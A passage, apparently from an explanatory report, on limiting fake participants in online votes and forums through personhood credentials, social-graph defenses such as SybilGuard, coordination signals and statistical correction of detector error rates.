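4. The phone sends the town her vote, the pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that 7F3A comes from the name of this vote and a secret that matches some key on the list. The town stores 7F3A and counts the vote.
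5. Maya comes back with a new email address and a different browser. The secret and the name of the vote have not changed, so her phone computes 7F3A again, and the town refuses the second vote. She can't make up another pseudonym, because she would have no valid proof to go with it.

On a restaurant review site, the same secret produces a different pseudonym, say 91C2. The town and the site can't link 7F3A to 91C2, even if they compare their records. The issuer can't link them either, because it never saw the secret.

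The town learns only that an enrolled person cast the vote. To count residents, it needs either an issuer that enrolls only residents or a second credential that proves where Maya lives.

Maya may also get credentials from more than one issuer. Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist so that nobody depends on a single one. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a design for websites that admit only visitors a person vouches for, gives the limit for a site that accepts several issuers. If issuer *i* allows each person kᵢ appearances in a period, one person can appear at most Σkᵢ times. With three issuers and one appearance each, Maya gets three votes. That is unfair to her neighbors, but far less than the student's 7.7 million comments to the FCC. The town can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that enroll different people, such as two regions that each accept only their own residents.

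If Maya loses her phone, her replacement credential has a new secret, so it produces a new pseudonym, and the town can't tell that she has already voted. The town could accept only keys that were on the list when voting opened, but then anyone who lost a phone after that but before voting couldn't vote. The issuer also has to cancel the old key, which is difficult if it kept no record of whose key it was. Adler and colleagues accept that an issuer may have to compromise on either privacy or reliable recovery.

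Their description is a sketch and does not specify the exact security guarantees. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) define these formally in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*. They describe an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that would do the whole job, then give efficient protocols meant to be as secure as that party. They also introduce a second kind of credential, which people issue to one another to record real-world dealings. Maya's employer and choir might each issue her one, and she could use them as evidence of her reputation as well as her existence.

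The framework relies on trusted authorities to establish that each person is unique. Its mathematical guarantees cover only what happens after the issuer accepts someone as a new person, so the issuer still has to make that decision correctly.

### Establishing that someone has not enrolled before

Issuers can use any of five main methods, or combine them.

| Method | What it shows | Main cost | Who may be left out |
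|---|---|---|---|
| Government document or wallet | A state has registered this person | Checking that the document is genuine | People without papers, including many refugees |
| Iris or face scan | This body has not enrolled before | Special scanners and sensitive data | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one |
| In-person gathering | This body was in one place at a set time | Travel and organization, at every round | People who are ill, working or caring for someone |
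| Vouching | Existing members accept this person | Members' time | Newcomers and isolated people |
| Live challenge | A human was probably present for a few seconds | Repeated interruptions for everyone | People whose disability makes the task hard |

Government documents are the easiest starting point where most people have them, but about 850 million people worldwide do not, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues. The issuer also has to check more than a photograph, since AI can generate a convincing picture of someone holding a driver's license. Modern passports and some national ID cards contain a chip with government-signed data, which is much harder to fake.

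### The European wallet at the end of 2026

The European Union is building the largest system of this kind. Under EU law, every member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official documents.

Most EU states will miss the deadline for their digital identity wallets. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had delivered. On December 2, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported a Latvian official's view that practically no country would meet the deadline. The two reports may be using different standards. According to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's state information authority, RIA, three countries had applied for official approval of their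 wallets by May. They may have working apps that aren't yet certified, because the European Commission is still developing the certification requirements.

Even a certified wallet would not yet stop Maya's second vote. Porcelli explains that a wallet must generate a pseudonym for any site that properly requests one, but that the current design also lets the user hold several pseudonyms at the same site and delete them. Maya could vote, delete 7F3A and return under a new pseudonym. The Commission has discussed limiting each person to a fixed number of pseudonyms to counter troll farms, and the wallet's designers consider this necessary in the long run, but no released wallet has such a limit.

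Until one does, a town could request identifying details from the wallet and keep its own list of who has voted. This would work, but voters would lose the anonymity that made the credential attractive. The town would also have to register with the authorities before its site could request anything from a wallet.

Porcelli proposes a way around registration. One registered issuer would check the wallet and give its owner a batch of anonymous tokens, which any site could accept without contacting the wallet. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognize them when their owner spends them. However, it can only limit tokens per pseudonym, so anyone who wants a second batch can create another pseudonym and present the wallet again. This design therefore also requires a change to the wallet.

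### Iris scans, gatherings and vouching

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a purpose-built device called the Orb. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and has since reported verifying about 18 million people, a figure Porcelli cites. That is about 0.2 percent of the world's population, so a consultation that accepted only World's verification would exclude almost everyone.

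An iris scan can show, without any documents, that a person has not enrolled before. Using special hardware for the scan matters because an attacker could feed an ordinary phone camera an AI-generated face. But outsiders can't easily confirm that a company's scanner has no hidden way to create false enrollments or copy data. World has published the schematics of its scanner, the Orb, which helps, although Adler and colleagues say this does not fully resolve the problem.

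By August 2024, regulators in several countries had investigated World, and some had banned or restricted its data collection for allegedly breaking local law. Some restrictions had already been lifted or overturned. An operator who wants to accept World's credential therefore has to check the current rules in each country where participants live.

World also has a commercial connection to the debate through Sam Altman, who co-founded both OpenAI and the company that led World's development. Adler and colleagues' paper has three corresponding authors, two of whom were at OpenAI, but it states that it does not endorse World or any other system.

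In-person gatherings don't require documents or scans. PopCoin and Encointer, two cryptocurrencies that aim to pay a basic income, give each attendee a token at a physical meeting, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025). The organizers can gather everyone inside, close the entrances, and give each person one token at the exit. If all meetings happen at the same time, nobody can attend two. A dishonest organizer could still keep extra tokens, so the meetings need observers.

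In Duniter, another basic-income currency system, existing members vouch for newcomers under rules about timing and how members are connected. Adler and colleagues consider vouching good evidence that somebody exists but weaker evidence that they have enrolled only once, because a person with two separate circles of friends might get a credential through each. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of such systems, notes that document checks also rest on trust, because their legitimacy comes from institutions such as national ID issuers.

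### Live challenges

Enrollment happens once, but an attacker may use the resulting identity for years. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes testing repeatedly for a human. In each period, every account has to solve a fresh puzzle within seconds to stay active. The system ties each puzzle to one account and one moment, so the attacker can't stockpile answers or reuse them.

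If one person can solve at most τ puzzles per period, an attacker with *m* people can keep at most *m*τ accounts active. For example, if τ is 20, 1,000 accounts require 50 people in every period. This makes a large collection of accounts expensive to maintain, but the limit is much looser than one account per person. It also protects a single vote less, because the attacker has to pay the workers for only one period.

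The calculation depends on puzzles that people can solve in seconds and software can't. Maleki and colleagues explicitly assume that such puzzles exist, and their initial experiment found some, but software may learn to solve them. Porcelli cites research in which challenge-based defenses were broadly ineffective against seven solving services and six AI agents, and a solver that adapts to new defenses recovered within months. An operator would have to keep inventing puzzles and asking honest participants to solve them.

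### Hiring real people

All five methods can work as designed and still admit an attacker who pays real people to enroll. Credential rental means paying to use someone's verified identity or account, much as fraudsters paid cardholders for a place on a credit card with a good history. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the guarantees of systems such as World's hold only if nobody resells, shares or automates the credentials.

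*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging a system by what an attacker must pay for each additional identity. Ideally, the first identity would be free and the second infinitely expensive. In practice, the price of an extra identity, which is c in the earlier test of whether an attack is profitable, is whatever a stranger charges for one.

In the consultation with 3,000 honest responses, phone codes for a fake majority cost about $780. If each response needed a credential and people rented theirs for $10, the same majority would cost just over $30,000. That would deter most attackers, but not a company that expects to gain $500,000. The company would also have to recruit 3,001 people, though, and any of them might tell a reporter.

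The $10 is a guess, and the true price could be lower. Adler and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to sell their only credential, because they would lose access to everything it unlocks. They would lose much less by renting it out for one vote. Maya would give up a say in the library's opening hours, which she may not care about, and could still use her credential everywhere else. Unlinkable pseudonyms also protect people who rent out their credentials, since the review site would never find out about the sold vote.

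The best evidence comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network that started in August 2019 and paid members for taking part. Members had to prove that they were human and unique by solving tests at the same moment. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that hidden pools of accounts formed quickly even though the tests verified humans. Some pools were cooperative, but "puppeteers" controlled most. At best, the puppeteers paid people to take the tests and then used the accounts themselves. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, a forum post about the study, reports that three entities controlled about 19 percent of the accounts and 24 percent of the rewards.

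Idena had only several thousand members in 2022, and its regular payments gave puppeteers a reason to collect accounts. The share of puppeteered accounts could be much lower in a library vote that pays nobody. Still, the study shows that a system can admit only unique humans while a few people control a large part of it.

People sell similar services elsewhere. By 2010, people were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand, according to Porcelli. Adler and colleagues note that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. They also cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022, a range too wide to give much idea of the trade's size. They expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them to AI, wherever a service doesn't limit how often a person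 can use a credential.

Some people will hand over a credential without being paid. An employer could tell staff to vote on their phones in front of a manager, or one member of a family could use everyone else's credentials. The attacker then pays almost nothing per identity, and the victims may be afraid to complain.

A credential also can't distinguish rental from honest delegation. If Maya has an AI assistant fill in the consultation for her, the response is still hers, but the town would receive the same proof if a lobbyist paid her $10 to let its software respond. Porcelli's design deliberately allows people to delegate to software and relies on the per-person limit to keep both uses small.

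### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to make credentials expire. A buyer who pays $10 for a credential that lasts a month has to pay $120 to use one all year. Honest people have to renew theirs just as often, and some will forget or give up. Expiry also doesn't protect a vote that ends before the credential expires.

The issuer can also periodically check that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled, for example by asking for another iris scan or passport check. This works against thieves and against people who sold a credential permanently. It is weaker against rental, because the owner can come back and pass the check for another payment, as Idena's hired participants did. Adler and colleagues add that such checks are hard to do privately, so some issuers may prefer short expiry dates.

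Limiting how often each person can appear on a site reduces what they can sell. In Porcelli's ideal version, each person can appear only once per site in each period, so Maya can't rent out her one appearance and also take part herself. The same limit would stop a teacher from keeping separate personal and professional accounts on a forum. Adler and colleagues leave open whether people should have a right to several verified pseudonyms in some settings.

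A service can raise the risk for sellers by permanently banning the pseudonym behind an abusive account. The person then can't open a new account the way spammers do now. But neither can someone who breaks a rule by accident or is banned by mistake, so permanent bans need an appeals process.

Idena responded to a crisis in 2022 with "sublinear identity staking". Staking means locking up money under an identity, and "sublinear" means that doubling the stake less than doubles its effect. This gives members something to lose, but it also lets people with savings benefit more from the system than people without.

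Coercion needs a different remedy. The town could let people vote online more than once and count only each person's last vote, so Maya could change hers after her manager left. This fails if the manager keeps her phone or makes her vote at the last minute. A polling booth protects her better because nobody else can see how she votes, but it requires the town to hold the vote in person.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

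Many people will not believe that a credential based on their passport is anonymous, and some of their reasons are good. The cryptography hides the link between Maya's pseudonyms, but the town and the review site may still recognize her by her internet address or browser. A dishonest site could tell her to upload her passport "to renew the credential". If the government runs the issuer, it can learn that she enrolled, though not what she did afterwards.

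Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups have warned that Europe's wallet could make people easier to track. Two of them, EDRi and epicenter.works, told the EU in March 2026 that its draft rules weakened the promise of untraceability and added mandatory facial biometrics, according to *EU Digital Identity Wallet* on the consultancy blog GDPRLocal. These objections concern how governments carry out the idea, and weak rules can compromise privacy even when a system's cryptography is good.

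Supporters reply that the realistic alternative is often worse. Porcelli cites research on US states that require websites to verify visitors, where one company serves more than 60 percent of the sites that verify. The company often collects face photographs, government IDs and the name of the site the person wants to visit. A credential that reveals only "one real person" would be a clear improvement for those visitors, but it would reduce privacy on a site that currently asks for nothing, which is a good reason not to ask for it there.

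The risk of excluding people is harder to address. Anyone without a document, a suitable phone or the confidence to use one could lose access to services that now accept everybody. Others may also dismiss what people write as the work of a bot if they choose not to verify themselves. Adler and colleagues suggest accepting several kinds of credential and requiring them only for optional features, not for basic access.

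For a public vote, this means keeping another way to take part, such as a staffed desk at the library. The alternative has to be about as hard to abuse as the credential, or attackers will use it instead. A desk where staff see each person costs money but keeps out software, which an online form with no checks would let through.

Issuers would also gain power over who can take part in public life online. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents or revoke them. A private issuer could favor its own business, and any issuer could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues propose outside audits and competing issuers, so that people who distrust one issuer can use another.

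Competition among issuers has drawbacks, because each additional issuer gives every person another possible identity and adds another organization that might cheat. In Porcelli's analysis, an issuer that skips its checks lets machines into every site that accepts it, until those sites remove it from their lists of accepted issuers. Whoever maintains these lists will have some of the power that competition was supposed to disperse.

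### How much proof to ask for

An operator can start by comparing what an attacker would gain with the cost of hiring enough real people to change the result. The levels below are for an operator who has already considered making the number of participants matter less.

| What is at stake | Reasonable proof | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff weigh arguments and ignore the count | None | More to read |
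| A readers' poll or a $1 voucher | A phone number, with a limit on accounts per number | Cheap fakes, which few attackers will bother to buy |
| An account's lasting influence | An optional credential with regular renewal, and more weight for accounts that have one | Rented accounts, and distrust of people without credentials |
| A vote that somebody might pay thousands of dollars to change | A credential based on a chipped document or a personal appearance, with a staffed alternative | Hired or pressured voters |
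| A legal right or a large public payment | A named person, checked against an official register | Stolen identities, errors in the register and the loss of anonymity |

The right level of proof depends more on the decision than on the kind of website. A credential would protect the library vote well and may be more than it needs. If the town used the same system to decide whether a developer could build on land worth millions, it could still require the credential, but letting the vote count settle the matter would be unwise.

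## Judging an account by its history and connections

A patient-support forum that asked for passports would lose many of the people it exists to help. Its operator can still look at what each account has done and who trusts it. But it is hard to tell an earned record from a fabricated history, which somebody made or borrowed to make an identity look established.

### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

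*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when people can freely drop a name with a bad reputation and come back under a new one. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) calls this practice whitewashing.

The 2001 paper describes an online group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members, who discovered that a girl they had been talking to for months was an impostor. Many parents stopped posting. The group began checking that its members really had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some innocent newcomers.

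A small market shows why the suspicion is hard to avoid. Suppose 1,000 traders meet in random pairs once a month. If both are honest, each gains $10. If one cheats, the cheat gains $20 and the other loses $10. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Every month 100 traders leave and 100 join.

If everybody trusts newcomers, a trader can cheat, collect $20 instead of $10, and return next month under a new name. Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues", which in this model means that established traders sometimes cheat them. For the remedy to work with these figures, established traders have to cheat in about 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers.

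A newcomer then loses 53 cents on average in the first month, while an established trader makes $10.58, so starting again costs about $11.11. A trader tempted to cheat has a 90 percent chance of still being in the market next month, so the expected cost of a new name is $10, which cancels the extra $10 from cheating.

About 53 of the 100 newcomers get cheated each month. Together the newcomers are $1,053 worse off than if everyone had trusted them. About half of that goes to the established traders and the rest is lost, which costs the market 5 percent of what it could have made.

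A harsher rule that stopped all trade forever after one act of cheating could in theory avoid this loss, because nobody would dare to cheat and newcomers could be trusted. But a single mistyped command would then end all trade. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than dues. They proposed a certificate limited to one per person in each community, an early version of the personhood credential.

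An operator who doesn't use credentials therefore has to accept some distrust of newcomers, but can keep it mild. In one online market for playing cards, the trader without a reputation sent a card first and then waited for the other trader to send one back. Similarly, a seller can wait for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping the goods.

### Counting the links that fakes cannot make alone

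An account's connections are a second kind of evidence. Simple vouching fails because fake accounts can vouch for one another. However, they cannot make honest people vouch for them, and *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) bases its defense on this limit.

A network of accounts can be drawn with each account as a dot and each relationship of trust as a line. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and connect them to each other, but a line between a fake and an honest account, called an attack edge, requires an honest person's agreement. If 1,000 fakes have only five attack edges in total, removing those five lines would cut all 1,000 off from the honest accounts. The designers assumed that large groups of honest people have more connections than that to the rest of the network.

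A random walk can exploit this bottleneck. It starts at one account, moves to a random friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on. If there are *n* honest accounts and *g* attack edges, a walk of *l* steps from a random honest account has at most a *gl/n* chance of crossing an attack edge. With a million honest accounts, 1,000 attack edges and 15 steps, the chance is at most 1.5 percent.

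In SybilGuard, each account sends out one long route, and the accounts along it record the sender's cryptographic key. Suppose Priya is deciding whether to accept Tom. She checks whether her route crosses his, then asks the account at the crossing whether it has recorded Tom's key. The routes are long enough that, if Priya and Tom are both honest, theirs will very probably cross.

Each account has a fixed rule for which line a route leaves by, depending on the line it arrived by. Two routes that cross the same line in the same direction therefore stay together from then on. All the routes that fakes send through one attack edge merge into a single path and differ only in how far along it they end. Each can register one key, so the number of fakes that get in through that edge is smaller than the number of steps in a route.

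Two years later, *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long route with many short ones and recorded keys only at the last line of each. Mohaisen and Kim give a typical route length of 10 to 15 steps in a network of a million accounts. Short routes from the fake region cannot get far among honest accounts, so fakes have fewer places to register.

Honest accounts' random samples still tend to overlap, for the same reason that two people in a classroom often share a birthday. If a network has a million lines and Priya and Tom each sample 1,000 at random, they have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one in common. With 2,000 each, the chance is 98 percent.

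Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated network with a million honest accounts.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack edge | Nearly 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest accounts | About 500 | Nearly 100,000 |
| Attack edges above which the method guarantees nothing | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |

Both methods make the number of fakes depend on how many honest people the attacker has deceived, which helps only if deceiving people is difficult. Neither identifies a particular account as fake with certainty.

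### Reputation scores that extra identities can raise

Many sites also turn links or ratings into a reputation score. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of these scores is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Their theorem covers symmetric scores, which depend only on the pattern of links, not on which account is which. PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages, is symmetric.

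In *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Levine, Shields and Margolin explain the weakness with a copying attack. Suppose a site has 500 accounts and the best-rated belongs to Rosa. An attacker creates 500 fakes and links them to one another exactly as the real accounts are linked. One fake then has the same position in the copy as Rosa has in the original. A formula that uses only the pattern of links must give that fake the same score as Rosa.

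Under a stronger version of the theorem, which Loiseau (2016) states in *Network Economics*, no symmetric ranking is fully protected even against an attacker who can add only one identity.

The theorem doesn't apply if an operator chooses a trusted starting point, such as a moderator the staff have met, and extends trust outward from there. The attacker can still copy the whole network, but the copy of the moderator has no special status.

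One such method treats links as pipes with limited capacity and scores each account by how much trust can flow to it from the moderator. An attacker can put a thousand fakes behind one account, but none can receive more than flows in through the attacker's links to other people. So extra identities can't raise the attacker's score, although they may improve the attacker's rank by reducing the flow to somebody else. PathRank, which uses the shortest path from the starting point, also prevents that gain in rank, because an attacker can lengthen only the paths that run through the attacker's own accounts, and the people at the end of those paths already rank below the attacker.

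However, a scoring method can stop fakes from raising a score without limiting how many fakes there are. Yu and colleagues point out that under such methods every fake can have as good a rating as its creator. This does little harm to someone choosing one babysitter, but it can ruin a vote. Mohaisen and Kim describe SumUp, a voting system that limits how many votes each link can carry, so a thousand fakes behind one attack edge have to share that edge's small capacity.

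### What happened on real social networks

SybilLimit and similar defenses assume that attack edges are scarce and that honest people are well connected to each other. Yu and colleagues tested the second assumption on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors. Random walks spread across these networks within 10 to 20 steps, which seemed to support the assumption.

Later measurements were less favorable. In *SoK*, a 2013 review, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues concluded that honest users form close communities with relatively few links from one community to another. Honest members of one community can therefore look just like fakes to someone in another. Recent immigrants who mostly know each other, for example, could fail the test.

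People with few friends fare even worse. SybilLimit is meant for networks where the operator has first removed accounts with fewer than five links, repeating the removal until every remaining account has at least five. This excludes honest newcomers who have too few links. In Alvisi and colleagues' data, it removed more than a third of the accounts in a Facebook sample and over 85 percent of those in a network of Wikipedia editors.

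The assumption that fakes have few links to real users (attack edges) held on one social network and failed on another. Tuenti, in Spain, found large clusters of fakes with few such links. On RenRen, in China, researchers found fakes that were isolated from one another but had each befriended many real people.

Alvisi and colleagues simulated the RenRen attack on their Facebook sample and measured how often each defense ranked a random honest account above a random fake one. Random ranking would do this 50 percent of the time. SybilGuard did so 44 percent of the time, SybilLimit 45 percent, and the best of the five methods tested 49 percent.

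Much simpler checks worked on RenRen. Real users accepted fewer than half of the friend requests that a typical fake account sent, and the account's friends rarely knew each other. A rule based on these two signs caught more than 98 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of real users.

A fake can evade this rule by befriending other fakes, but that makes it easier for the graph methods to catch. Suppose real people accept 10 percent of its requests. If it sends them ten requests, it gets one friend and nine refusals, so it needs eight more acceptances from other fakes to reach 50 percent. It then belongs to a cluster with few links to real people, which is what SybilLimit was designed to find. Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of defense.

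They also suggest a more modest goal than classifying every account. An operator can start from one trusted account and rank the others by how often random walks from it reach them, adjusting for each account's number of links. The walks keep returning to the trusted account, so they mostly stay in its community. In the Facebook sample, this method withstood about five times as many attack edges as SybilLimit before its accuracy fell to a similar level. However, it works well only within one community, and it too failed against the RenRen attack.

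### When AI personas make real friends

An AI persona that people like weakens both defenses. If real users accept 40 percent of its requests, it needs only two fake friends for every ten requests it sends to real users to pass the 50 percent test, and if they accept half, it needs none. It can also join the online group of a single choir or neighborhood and befriend people who already know each other, which defeats the second RenRen check.

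A thousand personas with a hundred real friends each would have 100,000 attack edges, about the number at which SybilLimit's guarantee stops holding in a network of a million. Paying people to maintain that many friendships would have been expensive, but AI has made maintaining them cheaper. The personas that one operator ran with Claude engaged with many real accounts.

Engagement is much weaker than trust, however. A person who replies to a stranger's joke has not vouched for them. Operators can make attack edges scarcer by ignoring follows, likes and replies and counting only links that require the honest person to risk or give up something. For example, a member who sponsors a newcomer could lose posting rights if the newcomer turns out to be fake. Fewer people will sponsor newcomers under such a rule, so isolated newcomers need another way to join.

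### Accounts that act together

Even personas with real friends have to act together if their controller wants to change a result. They may share infrastructure, act at the same times or make the same choices.

Shared infrastructure includes the devices, addresses and payment details that lenders use in link analysis. Levine and colleagues describe a version of this analysis for mobile networks, where all the identities on one phone appear to move together.

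Timing is harder to judge. Suppose two accounts are each active in 20 of the 720 hours in a month. If their activity were independent, they would overlap for about half an hour on average, so an overlap of 15 hours deserves attention. But people in one country sleep at similar times and react to the same news, so the operator should compare the pair with other accounts that share their location and interests.

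Comparing many accounts also produces false matches by chance. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance per pair will occur about 50 times. An operator who finds a suspicious group in March can reduce these false matches by checking whether the same accounts still act together in April.

Near-identical wording is a weaker clue now that AI can vary it. The accounts' choices may be a better one, as the uniform answers were in the UK consultation on smoking and vaping. On a review site, for example, forty accounts might rate the same six obscure businesses in the same order.

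None of these signs proves that the people are fake. Union members who respond to a consultation on the evening their union emails them are coordinated, and they may all paste in the same paragraph. An operator can contact a random sample of a suspicious group and ask each person a question that needs an individual answer, such as how the proposal would affect their street. AI can answer such questions too, so for an important decision it may be worth arranging a phone call or a meeting.

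Many of these checks work partly because attackers don't know about them. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compared the field, a patchwork of methods that often depend on secrecy, to cryptography before modern theory. The paper proposes a system that provably limits the damage each bad user can do, even under very pessimistic assumptions.

### How much to trust a detector

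A detector with low error rates can still flag many real people. The RenRen rule catches 98 percent of fakes and flags 0.5 percent of real users. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are fake, it catches 980 of them and flags 495 real users, so about a third of the flagged accounts are real. If only 100 are fake, it catches 98 and flags about 500 real users, so about five in six flagged accounts are real.

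Those rates are for the fakes on RenRen at the time. Recent survey experiments show that detection depends heavily on the attacker. Westwood's AI respondent passed almost every check, while in Zhang and colleagues' study the only agent to evade the tests was the one whose builder knew them. A vendor that advertises 99 percent accuracy should therefore be able to explain who built the fakes in its test and what they knew about the detector.

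Another problem with detectors of AI-written text is that real people also use AI to write. Suppose a consultation receives 9,500 responses from real people and 500 AI-written responses from fake people. If half of the real people also use AI, a perfect detector will flag 5,250 responses, about 90% of them from real people. Real detectors will also wrongly flag some people who didn't use AI.

An operator can still use such a detector to decide where to look first. If the share of machine-like responses on one side of an issue jumps from 30 to 95 percent overnight, that is a reason to examine how those responses arrived, but it doesn't justify deleting any of them.

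### What to count as history

An event should count toward an account's standing only if the account's owner could not have produced it alone. A post, an account anniversary or a compliment from another new account fails this test. A completed sale passes if money changed hands and the buyer is independent of the seller. Many confirmations mean little if they all come from one group, like those from the New Jersey ring's sham companies. An operator can count each confirming person once and give more weight to those connected to a trusted starting point.

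Work that anyone can check is better still. Levine and colleagues observe that a thousand identities cannot convince anyone that they have factored a large number unless they have done it. A correct bug fix is useful whoever wrote it. It shows that the account's owner can fix bugs, or has AI that can, but it doesn't show that the owner is a distinct person or will behave well next time.

An account should gain trust slowly enough that its owner would always lose more by abandoning it than they could gain by abusing it. In the market example, the gain from cheating must not exceed the cost of starting again multiplied by the chance that the trader wants to stay. If a replacement account costs $50 to build and that chance is 90 percent, the owner should not be able to gain more than $45 from a single abuse. For an attacker who plans to leave anyway, as Shanna Roberts's creator did, the chance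 is zero, so no amount of good history deters them. Operators therefore also need to limit what any account can do without a fresh check, and to set a shared limit for accounts that appear to be linked.

Finally, trust should not be transferable. If an account can sell its standing, the buyer benefits from someone else's good behavior. One patient attacker can also create a thousand trusted identities if an account can give standing to new accounts without giving anything up. Sponsors should instead have to divide a fixed allowance among the people they sponsor, as SumUp divides votes among links.

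Friedman and Resnick cite work by Steven Tadelis that offers an economic argument for allowing the sale of names. An owner who can sell a good name has a reason to behave well until the very end. This makes sense for a shop if the site announces the sale and watches the new owner closely, because customers may care more about the business than about who owns it. It makes much less sense for an account used to vote or give opinions, because the account's standing is supposed to be evidence about one particular person.

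## Estimating how many participants are fake and counting opinions anyway

A town that checks phone numbers, credentials and account histories will still let in some fake participants, and it has to announce a result without knowing which entries are theirs. But it can estimate how many fakes there are and count opinions in a way that keeps that many fakes from overturning the result.

### From flagged entries to fake ones

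The number of entries a detector flags can differ greatly from the number of fakes, because the detector misses some fakes and flags some real people. Its *sensitivity* is the share of fakes it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of real people it does not flag.

If a share p of all entries is fake, the detector rightly flags sensitivity × p of the entries and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). The operator sees only the total:

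flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected share of fakes:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 responses, and a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity flags 1,000 of them. The share of fake responses, corrected for the detector's errors, is (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9.1 percent. The table compares this consultation with one in which 1 percent of the responses are fake.

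| | 9.1 percent fake | 1 percent fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake responses | 909 | 100 |
| Fakes the detector flags | 818 | 90 |
| Real people it flags | 182 | 198 |
| Share of flagged responses from real people | 18 percent | 69 percent |

As with the RenRen rule, most flags are wrong when fakes are rare enough. The estimate also becomes sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. In the second consultation, the operator sees 288 flags and estimates that 1 percent of participants are fake. If the true specificity were 99 percent, the correct estimate would be 2.1 percent, and if it were 97 percent, the estimate would fall below zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that an impossible estimate means the assumed error rates do not fit the data.

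An operator can also use the formula to correct a result without deciding which participants are fake. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 responses support a proposal and 4,000 oppose it, and the detector flags 900 supporters and 100 opponents. Applied to each side separately, the formula gives about 886 fake supporters and 23 fake opponents. That leaves roughly 5,114 real supporters and 3,977 real opponents, so support among real people is 56 percent instead of 60. Deleting every flagged response would give almost the same figure, 57 percent, but would discard the responses of about 182 real people.

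The correction assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate on both sides. If a campaign group gives its supporters an AI tool for drafting responses, a detector of AI-written text will wrongly flag real people on that side more often. The operator then needs separate error rates for each side.

### Learning the error rates

An operator can measure the detector's sensitivity by planting fake accounts. Staff create the accounts, send them through the normal process, count how many the detector flags, and remove them all before counting opinions.

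GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports a test of this kind on the federal health insurance Marketplace. GAO invented 20 people and applied for subsidized coverage for them. The Marketplace approved 19 and later cancelled one for missing documents, according to The Washington Times. The other 18 still had coverage in September 2025, at a cost of over $10,000 a month.

GAO warns that its result does not generalize to all enrollees. Twenty cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and GAO's fakes may be harder or easier to detect than a criminal's. An operator who plants only clumsy fakes will overestimate the detector's sensitivity, so people who know how the detector works should build some of the fakes.

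To measure specificity, the operator needs people it knows are real from other evidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a dispute over a study that assumed respondents who failed attention checks were bots. A critic pointed out that humans fail such checks at similar rates.

The operator can instead contact a random sample of participants. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten US agencies. Depending on the agency, 48 to 87 percent confirmed that they had sent the comment, and 5 to 30 percent said they had not. But the survey could not check most comments at eight of the agencies, because those comments had no email address. A fraudster who controls an inbox can also confirm a fake comment. Email surveys are therefore better at detecting the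 misuse of real people's names than at detecting invented people. A phone call or a visit gives stronger evidence that a participant exists.

The sample has to include entries the detector did not flag. Otherwise the operator learns how many flags are wrong but not how many fakes the detector missed.

The uncertainty of the estimate depends heavily on the number of test cases. Suppose the rates in the first example came from tests on 200 known fakes and 200 known real people. The standard formula then gives a margin of plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, approximately, around the 9.1 percent estimate. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, so testing 2,000 real people instead would cut the margin to about 1 point, while testing more fakes would hardly change it. These margins are approximate, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation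 under misclassification* notes that intervals based on this formula perform poorly, so important decisions need a better method.

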